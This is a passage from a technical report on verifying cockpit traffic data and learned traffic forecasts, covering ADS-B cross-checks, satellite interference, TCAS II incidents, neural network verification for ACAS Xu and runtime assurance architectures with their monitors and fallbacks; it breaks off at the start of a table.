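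Ground stations relay radar positions to the cockpit through a service called Traffic Information Service – Broadcast in SLCAA's *Part 10D Surveillance and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2022), the rules of Sierra Leone's aviation authority. The radar does not need the intruder's satellite receiver, but the cockpit display uses the ownship's satellite position to work out the intruder's relative position. Some ground stations also rebroadcast ADS-B messages, including any errors in them. A display that labels both kinds of data only as coming from the ground would not show whether a position came from radar or from ADS-B.

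### When one fault in twenty is shared

Suppose that each of two sources is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If they are independent for every fault, they are wrong together in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or once in a million. If 5% of each source's faults are common-cause failures, which make both wrong at once, the probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051

This is 51 in a million, about 50 times as often, and the shared faults account for almost all of it.

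Shared faults are also harder to notice because they tend to produce the same wrong position in both sources, so the two pass a comparison. Sources that fail separately usually give different wrong positions, so comparing them still reveals an error.

If a developer makes both sources ten times more reliable, joint failures become a hundred times rarer when the sources are independent, but only ten times rarer when 5% of the faults are still shared. Adding a third source with the same shared faults leaves the joint failure rate at about 50 in a million. To lower it to two in a million, the developer would have to cut the shared portion of faults from 5% to 0.1%.

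Testing is a slow way to measure that portion. At a rate of 51 joint failures per million cases, a developer would need about 100,000 cases with known true positions to expect five joint failures. Developers therefore have to look for shared faults by analysis, tracing each source back through its software, power supply, antennas and radio frequencies to the original measurement.

### How TCAS II checks a broadcast position

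Some versions of TCAS II already compare ADS-B with an independent measurement. Engineers developed this technique, hybrid surveillance, to reduce radio congestion. TCAS II interrogates transponders on one frequency and they reply on another, and in busy airspace the number of interrogations can force it to shorten its range. ADS-B positions arrive without any interrogation, but TCAS II would lose its independence if it simply trusted them. According to *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance*, the system checks each aircraft when it first acquires it and changes its method as the aircraft approaches:

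1. TCAS II interrogates the intruder's transponder and measures the range.
2. It calculates the range again from the ownship's satellite position and the position in the intruder's ADS-B message.
3. If the two ranges agree closely enough, it follows the intruder mainly by ADS-B and interrogates it less often.
4. When the intruder becomes a near threat, TCAS II goes back to regular interrogation.

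To measure the range r, the unit times the interval T between interrogation and reply, subtracts the transponder's standard delay of 128 microseconds and halves the rest, because the signal travels both ways:

r = c(T − 128 µs) / 2

where c is the speed of light. For an intruder 3 nautical miles away, the interval is 165 microseconds, of which only 37 are travel time. The delay therefore has to be very consistent. Its permitted error of 0.25 microseconds changes the range by about 37 m, and the permitted variation from one reply to the next adds another 12 m.

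In *Comparison of Active TCAS Slant Range Measurements with Interpolated Passive Position Reports*, Thompson (2000) tested whether the two ranges agree, using recordings of 20 encounters among four aircraft, made mainly around Los Angeles in June 1999. In every encounter, the difference stayed within the 200 m that the international limit allowed at the time. This is good evidence that a 200 m limit seldom rejects sound equipment, but it doesn't show how many wrong positions the limit would catch, because the flights included no deliberately false ones.

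A comparison of ranges alone misses many errors. Suppose the intruder is 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) away, and its ADS-B position is 1.5 km off to one side, at right angles to the line between the two aircraft. The false position is then

√(5,556² + 1,500²) = 5,755 m

from the ownship, a difference of just 199 m, and it passes. TCAS II also measures bearing, but it would have to be accurate to better than 15 degrees to expose this error. The discrepancy in range may grow as the aircraft move, so repeated checks are more effective than a single one. They also catch errors that begin after the first check.

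The FAA draft requires more confirmation for outputs with greater consequences. ACAS Xa can use ADS-B positions for its advisories after validating them by interrogation. An optional feature also displays aircraft that transmit ADS-B but have no working transponder. For these aircraft, whose positions are unconfirmed, it can issue a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilot to look outside, but never a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb or descend.

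Combining two sources can also introduce faults that neither has alone. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2015) added requirements to prevent spurious resolution advisories when TCAS II switches from ADS-B broadcasts to interrogation. No "residue" of the ADS-B data may remain in the track after the switch.

The ownship in the circuit has only an ADS-B receiver, so it cannot make this check. A simple interrogator with an omnidirectional antenna would measure range but not bearing, so it would miss the sideways error. In research for the FAA, the avionics company Sagetech investigated which parts of an ADS-B report such a system can verify fully, partly or not at all, and whether it can flag reports of aircraft that do not exist.

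### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so other transmissions can easily disrupt them. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing supplies false ones. A jammed receiver often loses its position, which other aircraft can notice, but an aircraft with a spoofed receiver may broadcast a false position as if it were valid. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference (2025)* describes widespread interference near conflict zones, visible in the positions that aircraft broadcast. *Chasing Lightning (2026)* reports a steep rise in disruption over the past five years and traces one powerful, intermittent source to a satellite that is not part of any navigation system, so interference can also occur far from a conflict.

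ADS-B quality codes should warn other aircraft when a position is degraded, but they often fail when the position jumps. In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) analysed 607 million ADS-B reports from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. They looked for positions that implied a speed above 650 metres per second. For each one, they fitted a smooth curve to neighbouring reports from the same aircraft and tested whether the suspect position was unusually far from both the curve and the previous report.

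In the 34 days when an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea, 3,065 false positions were confirmed. More than 99% of these had quality codes that met the US minimum, so an aid that relied on the codes would have accepted nearly all of them.

That does not mean that the codes fail in 99% of interference cases. The search excluded aircraft that stopped transmitting a position, and because it looked for jumps in position, it could have missed positions that drifted slowly away from the true track. Park and colleagues had no direct measurements of the interference. They inferred it from the anomalies, which formed 250 regional clusters while the notice was in force, compared with none in the four weeks before and 19 in the month after.

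A crude check can easily produce false disagreements. In the same data, 54,309 positions exceeded the speed limit during the notice period, nearly 18 for every one that Park and colleagues confirmed. Timing errors in the ground receivers can make an aircraft appear to jump even though its broadcast positions lie on a smooth track. An aid that discarded an intruder at every apparent jump would often discard good data.

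A cockpit aid could compare each position with the intruder's own track in this way, but it would need different settings. The reported position of an aircraft flying at 100 knots could jump several hundred metres between reports one second apart and still imply a speed below 650 metres per second. The check also uses a single source, so it can detect a sudden change but not a position that was wrong from the start.

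Interference can affect the ownship and the intruder together. In one event on 5 January 2026, 6 of 14 aircraft crossing an area about 65 km wide transmitted false positions. The effects were unequal, so a developer can't assume that interference will shift two aircraft by the same amount in the same direction and leave their relative position correct. The aid also can't treat ADS-B reports from several aircraft as independent evidence that satellite navigation is working in the area.

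### The false alerts near Washington

Interrogation avoids satellite errors, but it depends on radio frequencies that are also subject to interference. In the first week of March 2025, aircraft near Reagan National Airport in Washington received ten false resolution advisories, and three broke off their approaches, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* reports that one crew told the controller "there was something diving straight onto us". The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic.

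The FAA analysed radio transmissions in the area and, according to the House letter, traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system on condition that it used certain frequencies and filters, and concluded that the Secret Service had not met those conditions or given notice. Ted Cruz gave a slightly different account at a Senate hearing, saying that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS despite a warning from the FAA. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed this.

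Responsibility for the alerts remained in dispute. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the agency's denial and an ongoing investigation. Nearly a year later, Shepardson (2026), in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, still attributed the alerts to testing by both organisations, citing the FAA and Cruz. The evidence that counter-drone equipment caused the alerts is therefore stronger than the evidence about who was operating it.

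Suppressing a resolution advisory unless ADS-B shows an aircraft in the same place would suppress correct advisories about aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B. It might also have prevented the false advisories, but a missing resolution advisory is usually far more dangerous than a false one. Engineers could still use ADS-B afterwards to see that TCAS II had reported an aircraft that no other source detected.

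### What can check a forecast

Interrogation, radar and cameras can show where the intruder is now, but not whether it will turn in ten seconds. A position check can therefore succeed while the forecast is wrong, as with the visitor in the circuit, whose ADS-B position is accurate throughout. A forecast can be checked only against another forecasting method, physical limits, declared intent or what the aircraft does next.

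A straight-line forecast can serve as a second method, but it will differ from the learned predictor's forecast whenever the predictor predicts a turn, correctly or not. A difference therefore shows that the outcome depends on a manoeuvre, but not which forecast is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove the forecasts right, because both methods use the same ADS-B track and may miss a turn that the pilot has already decided to make.

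Checking a forecast against physical limits can show that it is wrong, but never that it is right. One forecast from Xiang and Chen's predictor was 5.5 km off in altitude, and the aircraft would have had to climb or descend at about 6,000 feet per minute or more to follow it. A simple check on climb rate and ground level would have rejected it. The same check would accept a forecast of the turn that the visitor does not make, because a light aircraft can easily make that turn.

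A pilot's radio call can contradict a forecast before the aircraft's movement does. If the visiting pilot announces a plan to fly farther out before turning, the aid's forecast of an earlier turn is probably wrong. But a pilot can announce a turn and then delay it, and an aid without speech recognition can't use the call.

The aircraft's subsequent movement is the most reliable test, but it takes time. Five seconds into a standard-rate turn, the intruder's heading has changed by 15 degrees and it is only 33 m to the side of its old track. At the minimum ADS-B quality, the permitted velocity error alone can change the apparent heading by 11 degrees, and the position error can exceed 33 m. After ten seconds, a turn would have changed the heading by 30 degrees and moved the intruder 130 m sideways, so if the data show neither, the aid can rule out a turn with fair confidence. By then, two aircraft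 closing at 200 knots are a kilometre nearer to each other, and half of the 20 seconds that TCAS II allows for a traffic advisory at this altitude has gone.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

If the sources disagree, the aid can vote, take the more cautious answer, show both or withdraw its output. The choice also depends on how large a difference counts as disagreement, because a limit tighter than the sources' normal errors will keep rejecting good data.

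Voting needs at least three independent sources. If three independent sources are each wrong once in 1,000 cases, two or more are wrong at once in about three cases per million. If two of the sources are ADS-B displays fed by the same messages, they outvote the third whenever the messages are wrong, and the result is no more reliable than ADS-B alone. Voting between forecasts makes even less sense, because four models trained on the same local flights can all predict a turn, outvote the straight-line forecast and still be wrong about a visiting aircraft.

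Taking the more cautious answer means alerting if either source indicates a conflict. Suppose an aid has two detectors like the one in the earlier example, each with a 1% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected results for the same 100,000 encounters, 100 of which are real conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts missed, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
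|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Alert if either detects a conflict | 0.01 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Alert only if both detect one | 2 | 10 | 91% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes 99% of the false alarms and misses only one more conflict. Much of this benefit would disappear if both detectors used the same ADS-B messages, because they would share many of their false alarms. The rule also misses every conflict with an aircraft that only one detector can detect.

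When the aid directs a manoeuvre, there may be no cautious choice. If one source places the intruder 200 feet above the ownship and another 200 feet below, climbing is dangerous if the first is right and descending is dangerous if the second is. The aid can still warn the pilot that an aircraft is close and that its altitude is uncertain.

Showing both answers keeps all the information but leaves the decision to the pilot, who may have only seconds. Morast notes that crews may look outside or at other displays to confirm a resolution advisory before obeying it, and that this can delay their response. Showing both works better when the forecast is a minute ahead, because the pilot has time to look for the intruder or ask about its intentions by radio.

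Withdrawing the output replaces misleading information with missing information, which the approval rules usually treat as less severe. The aid should still withdraw as little as possible, because deleting an aircraft would leave an empty patch of screen that looks like clear airspace. If the forecast is in doubt, the aid can remove the predicted path and keep the aircraft symbol. If the position is in doubt, it can show a larger region that includes both reported positions, or at least a warning that traffic is nearby.

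### Überlingen and the need for a settled priority

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute before the collision. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet and had TCAS II.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
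|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS II gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew starts down; at the same moment TCAS II advises it to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS II tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice the call |
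| 8 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the advisories, and he told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

Either source alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS II issued compatible advisories, which would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both were told to descend.

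TCAS II could reverse its advisories, but the two aircraft did not meet the conditions for a reversal as they descended together. One condition was that the aircraft had passed each other's altitude by more than 100 feet. According to the FAA booklet, version 7.1 later improved the reversal logic for such vertical chases.

The crews had no consistent rule about whether the controller's instructions or those from TCAS took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual treated correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international procedures left room for the pilot's judgement. The Boeing operator based its training on FAA guidance, which the BFU considered clear.

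*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning, a near-collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board. TCAS issued correct advisories then too, but a trainee controller gave one crew a conflicting instruction.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave resolution advisories priority in November 2003.

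This rule remains sound despite the false alerts near Washington, because it does not depend on TCAS II always being right. TCAS II coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, while a controller may speak to only one crew and see a change of altitude several seconds late. If each crew decides for itself which source to trust, they may choose differently, and their manoeuvres can cancel each other out even if both decisions were reasonable.

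Before anyone flies with a learned aid, its developer has to decide which source takes priority when the forecast conflicts with another. On an aircraft with TCAS II, a resolution advisory should override the forecast, and the aid should remove any predicted path that might encourage the crew to act against the advisory. In the circuit, a sighting of the intruder or a clear radio call from its pilot should take priority over the predicted path. The forecast may add a warning, but it should not cancel one based on the intruder's measured position and speed.

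## Runtime assurance: limiting what an unproven function can do

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network before it is used in flight. If they could prove enough about a learned predictor, it would not need runtime checks. Researchers have come closest with the small networks developed for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X.

### What researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks

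In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 prototype networks made to replace the large ACAS Xu tables. Each network takes measurements such as the distance to the intruder, the angles between the aircraft and their speeds, and selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

Each network has 300 artificial neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Fixing which neurons output zero reduces the network to a linear formula. A standard algorithm, the simplex method, can then determine whether any input in a given range breaks a given rule. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking them all by starting with values that may not match the neurons' behaviour, correcting the mismatches one at a time, and splitting the problem into two cases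 only when necessary.

With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes would not alter the advisory. These results hold for every input in the stated ranges, which testing could not show. However, they depend on correct measurements and cover only the advisory at one moment, so they don't show that following it prevents a collision.

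The tools have improved a lot since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest that included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each pairing a network with a property. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 47.

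Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best tool settled 160 of 200 problems about image classifiers. The tools can also be wrong. On the ACAS Xu problems, the organisers penalised three of the thirteen tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if a tool reports that none exists, users have to trust it. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that others can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways of shortening such proofs, with the ACAS Xu networks among its examples.

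### Why a forecast resists the same treatment

The ACAS Xu proofs required a written specification of what the networks should do. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated nine properties. A network that advises "clear of conflict" about a close intruder on a collision course is wrong whatever the intruder's pilot intends.

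A traffic forecast depends on what the other pilot intends to do. No specification defines this, and a local pilot and a visitor may fly identical tracks until one of them turns.

A developer could still prove weaker properties, for example that no predicted path requires an impossible rate of climb, but the turn wrongly predicted for the visitor would satisfy that property. Another property to prove could be that a shift of a few metres in one reported position never changes the forecast much. That would make it harder to recognise turns early, because five seconds into a standard-rate turn the aircraft is only 33 m to the side of its old track, and the predictor has to respond strongly to such small differences.

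Model size is a lesser obstacle than the missing specification. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000 parameters if its layers are equal in size, while the smallest FlowATC model has 1.5 million. Better tools may be able to handle the larger model, but they can't provide the specification.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

Runtime assurance limits the effects of a function without proving the function itself. A runtime monitor, a simple and separately assured program, checks the function during flight. If a check fails, a switch replaces the function's output with that of a proven fallback.

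Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method). Seto and co-workers described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they were running. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller normally controls the system, and a simpler, well-proven one, which doesn't have to perform as well, takes over when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the architecture separates capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the monitor permits it.

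Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory adopted the term "run time assurance" in 2013, and a 2015 study extended the method to several layers of monitors and fallbacks. In 2016 Hook and colleagues proposed it for cheap autopilots in light aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, published a standard for the method, F3269-17, in 2017 and revised it as F3269-21 in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of manned aircraft. It allows a person to act as the unproven function or as the fallback.

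### The parts, in order of data flow

ASTM calls the unproven function a complex function, and everything around it must be assured. The table applies the five parts of ASTM's architecture to the traffic aid.

| Part | General task | In the traffic aid | High assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassured function | Produces the output that nobody can prove | Predicts the intruder's path | No |
| Input manager | Validates incoming data before the other assured parts use them | Checks the age, quality codes and consistency of ADS-B positions | Yes |
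| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects the source of the output | Checks the predicted path | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Changes what the screen shows | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces an output that keeps the system safe | Supplies a simpler picture | Yes |

The input manager is necessary because even a perfect monitor can give the wrong result if its data are bad. ASTM suggests comparing independently measured quantities using known models of behaviour. In the traffic aid, the input manager might compare the speed an intruder reports with the distance between its reported positions. If both come from the same faulty satellite receiver, though, they may agree and still be wrong.

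The monitor can examine the function's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or both. An autopilot monitor can check only whether the aircraft stays within its limits. A traffic aid's monitor has to examine the aid's forecasts, because watching the aircraft's behaviour may reveal a problem only when another aircraft is already very close.

Nagarajan and colleagues say that the assured parts need the assurance level that the function they limit would otherwise have needed. If the regulator grades misleading forecasts as major, the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback all need level C software. This approach saves work because developers apply that level to a few short programs instead of a network that cannot meet it.

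How much assurance the network itself still needs is less settled. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) say that designers who use this architecture must still assure the function. They note that ASTM also warns against using it to make up for poor design, although its standard is meant for functions that have not gone through the usual process. Their position seems safer for a traffic aid, because a predictor that failed its checks every few minutes would leave the pilot with the fallback most of the time, even if the monitor caught every error.

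The designer must also define coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitored function may operate. In all of those conditions, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a suitable fallback must be available. For instance, if there is no way to check forecasts at an unfamiliar airport, the aid should not show them there.

ASTM wants developers to be able to improve the unassured function after approval with few changes to the approved parts. This would help with learned predictors, which become less accurate when traffic changes. But a retrained model may make different kinds of errors, so the developer would still need to check that the old monitor detects them.

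### Ground collision avoidance and the monitor's threshold

The standard example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US fighter jets. Here the unassured function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and calculates an escape manoeuvre. If the aircraft is about to run out of room for that manoeuvre, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

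Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* reports that research on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System began in the mid-1980s and finished in 2011. The US Air Force fitted the system to F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 fleet received it in late 2019. By the time of their presentation, it had been credited with saving nine lives.

The monitor's threshold must leave enough time for the recovery to finish before the aircraft crosses the hard limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions, preserves the 2017 wording on how to work out this timing. The designer adds up the delays in collecting and checking data, in deciding and switching, and before the fallback acts, plus the time the recovery itself takes.

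For example, suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 m of altitude every second. It pulls out along a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, which costs another 214 m. If the delays add up to one second and the designer allows a 50 m buffer, the trigger altitude is

125 + 214 + 50 = 389 m

above the ground. One more second of delay raises it to 514 m. The system would then interrupt more dives from which the pilot was going to recover anyway, and the 2017 edition warns that nuisance triggers undermine confidence in the system.

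Ground collision avoidance suits this architecture unusually well. Terrain doesn't move, so a map and simple physics are enough to predict a collision. The fallback, pulling up, is also nearly always right because it takes the aircraft away from the ground. Traffic is harder to avoid because another aircraft can turn or climb, and no single manoeuvre by the ownship avoids it in every case.

### Fourteen tests on an F-16

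Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer form of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly from pilot to fallback. It mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The share λ depends on the remaining safety margin h, which the program finds by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state:

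λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a constant that sets how sharply the system intervenes. With a large margin, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At zero margin, λ is one and the fallback has full control. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

The pilot deliberately tried to break several limits: an altitude floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted area, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g on the load the pilot feels. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed inside the altitude and area limits. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because the response of the real controls was more complicated than in the model. When the pilot kept trying to cross an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. The system also began to intervene rather far from the floor.

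Fourteen successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, even if each test counts as an independent trial. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft without wind. Singletary also heads a company that develops such systems for commercial use. None of the tests involved avoiding another aircraft, which the researchers list as future work. The limits in these flights were fixed and known exactly, whereas a traffic aid has to deal with an intruder whose next position is unknown.

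### From controls to a display

The system examples in the ASTM standard all concern aircraft control: ground collision avoidance, a learned autopilot, an adaptive flight controller and a drone that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. The standard has no worked example of a display. However, Nagarajan and colleagues say that the architecture could also limit functions such as sensor fusion, and Brat and Pai count a warning or a shutdown as a valid response.

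One of Brat and Pai's examples is similar to a check on a display, because it protects the pilot from bad information without steering anything. A satellite navigation receiver can measure its distance to more satellites than it needs to calculate a position, then check whether the measurements agree. If they don't, it warns that the position may be unreliable. A traffic aid lacks this kind of redundancy, because there is no second measurement of what the intruder's pilot is going to do.

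*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. Monitors made their own estimates from satellite, inertial and conventional image data, and the system could let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or stop it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers then ran an afternoon test with a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

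A traffic aid can also respond in stages, by removing part of the forecast before removing all of it. But it has no equivalent of stopping, because both the aircraft in the circuit and the intruder keep flying whatever the screen shows.

The switch is also less effective for a display than for an autopilot. Disconnecting a faulty autopilot stops its commands, but after the switch removes a wrong forecast, the pilot still remembers it and may already have slowed down because of it. The display reaches a safe state only when the pilot has stopped relying on the forecast, and no sensor on the aircraft measures that.

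### Four possible fallbacks

Suppose the learned predictor has shown the visiting aircraft in the circuit turning onto the downwind leg, and the monitor rejects that path because the aircraft has flown past the turn. The aid could replace the rejected path in four ways.

**A straight-line forecast** is simple enough to assure, and in this case it is correct because the visitor is still flying straight. It also shows the pilot where the visitor is heading. However, learned forecasts may fail their checks most often when an aircraft is manoeuvring, which is when a straight line is least accurate. If the visitor begins the turn just after the aid switches to the straight-line forecast, that forecast will be off by 1.1 km after 30 seconds.

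**A wider region** shows that the aid no longer has a reliable path. The reachable set would be the most cautious choice, but it would fill much of the circuit and cover other aircraft on the screen. A smaller region would be easier to read, but its size would have to be based on past errors, and the failed check suggests that this aircraft isn't behaving like those in the record.

**Showing only the present position** gives the pilot the same information as a plain ADS-B display, which pilots already use. The pilot then has to judge the intruder's movement, which takes attention away from other tasks. If the other aircraft on the screen still have predicted paths, the one without may look stationary or unimportant. Alerts that depend on the forecast also stop, unless a separate program continues to check for conflicts.

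**A visible "prediction unavailable" message** warns the pilot not to rely on the aid, so they can look outside or use the radio instead. But it may appear while the pilot is busy looking for the other aircraft, and it doesn't show where that aircraft is. If the message appears several times in every circuit, pilots will probably stop reading it.

When a check rejects a forecast, the best fallback seems to be to show the intruder's present position, indicate clearly that the aid has no prediction for it, and give conflict warnings from a separate straight-line check. This keeps the information that doesn't depend on the rejected forecast. It is suitable only if the position is sound, because a straight line drawn from a stale position has the same error. The fallback therefore has to depend on which check failed.

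### Silent reversion and flicker

If the aid replaces a learned forecast with a straight line and does not indicate the change, the pilot has no reason to read the new line differently. In the circuit, a curved path that suddenly becomes straight looks like a prediction that the intruder will not turn, when the aid has only stopped predicting turns. The display is then misleading even though the monitor, switch and fallback all worked as designed. Any fallback that resembles the normal display therefore needs a visible label.

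Flicker occurs when a forecast lies so close to the monitor's limit that small errors in the data push it back and forth across, and the aid keeps changing what it shows. If the monitor ran once a second and each check had an independent 50% chance of passing, the display would change about 30 times a minute. Nagarajan and colleagues call this chattering and tell designers to prevent it.

The usual remedy is to make the function harder to restore than to remove. In the same example, if the aid removes a forecast after one failed check but restores it only after five passes in a row, the forecast would take an average of 62 seconds to return. Real errors tend to persist from one second to the next, so the actual interval would differ. Under this rule, one bad position report can keep a good forecast off the screen for a minute. Requiring several failed checks before removing a forecast would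 make this happen less often, but would leave a wrong path on the screen for longer.

### The argument and its three premises

The case for runtime assurance can be set out as a short argument:

1. The monitor is simpler than the function, so engineers can prove that it works.
2. The monitor detects every dangerous output in time.
3. The fallback is safe whenever the monitor invokes it.

If all three conditions hold, the system is safe whatever the unproven function does. They nearly hold for ground collision avoidance, but each is harder to satisfy for traffic prediction.

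**Is the monitor simpler?** A few lines of code can check that a predicted path starts at the intruder's latest position and requires no impossible climb or turn. Such monitors are much simpler than the predictor, but they would accept a forecast of any turn a light aircraft can make. A monitor could reject the wrong forecast of the visitor's turn in the circuit before the aircraft flew past that point only if it could predict that this pilot would fly farther out. It would then be a second traffic predictor, also without a specification. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For forecasts, they can do so only by accepting that the monitor will miss some dangerous errors.

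A forecast can be dangerous because it shows a false conflict or misses a real one. False conflicts are easier to catch because the forecast identifies a particular aircraft and the place where the paths meet. The monitor can then test whether the intruder could get there, and the pilot can look for it. A forecast that misses a conflict looks like any harmless forecast, so nothing in the output indicates that it needs checking.

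Missed conflicts are also harder to find because they are so rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 encounters, the detector gives 1,098 alerts, 999 of them false, and misses one real conflict. A monitor for false alerts has to examine only those 1,098 encounters, and about nine in ten contain an error. To find the missed conflict, a monitor has to search the 98,902 encounters without an alert. If it wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless ones, it adds 989 false alerts in order to catch one real conflict.

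Developers also get less practice at catching missed conflicts than false alerts. A pilot who receives a false alert may complain, and the recording shows that the aircraft was never a threat. When the aid misses a conflict and the pilots happen to see each other, there may be no report.

The monitor could catch every missed conflict by flagging any intruder able to reach the ownship, but in a traffic circuit that would include nearly every aircraft nearby. Cofer's design for a learned collision avoidance function avoids this by guaranteeing safe separation only "given assumptions about traffic behavior". These assumptions make the problem manageable, but a visiting pilot who turns late may break them.

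Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. A pull-up can meet this requirement because the system performs it and the designer can calculate how much height it needs. Whether a display fallback is safe depends on what the pilot does next and how much time is left.

If the aid predicts the visitor's turn 20 seconds before the two aircraft would meet, ruling out that turn takes about half the time. In the remaining ten seconds, a pilot who responded as quickly and firmly as TCAS II assumes would climb only about 90 feet. Many light aircraft can't climb at the assumed 1,500 feet per minute. None of the four displays would be safe at that point.

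The monitor could reject the forecast earlier, but with less evidence it would also reject many correct forecasts. This tradeoff is milder in ground collision avoidance because terrain, unlike traffic, does not move.

The fallback and monitor must also keep working under the conditions that make the function fail, as Brat and Pai require. In an aid with only an ADS-B receiver, the predictor, the monitor and every fallback use the same transmitted position, so one false position can cause them all to fail.

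Because of these problems, no one can guarantee that the learned forecast is right or that the monitor will catch it when it is wrong. A narrower guarantee is possible if the predictor can never cancel a warning from the separate straight-line check. The aid will then warn of every conflict that this check detects, however bad the learned forecast is. But it will also keep warning about local pilots who were going to turn in time, and avoiding those warnings is one of the main reasons to use a learned predictor.

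## What runtime monitors can detect

A monitor can be useful even if it misses some dangerous forecasts, as long as its developer knows which faults it catches. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three families by what they examine: the conditions in which the model operates, how closely its input resembles its training data, and signs of error in its internal values or output. A monitor can check the first two before the model runs, but the third only afterwards.

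A monitor on a traffic predictor's output can check whether a predicted path is physically possible, how large its stated uncertainty is, or whether it agrees with the forecast from a second earlier.

### Five kinds of check

| What the monitor examines | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
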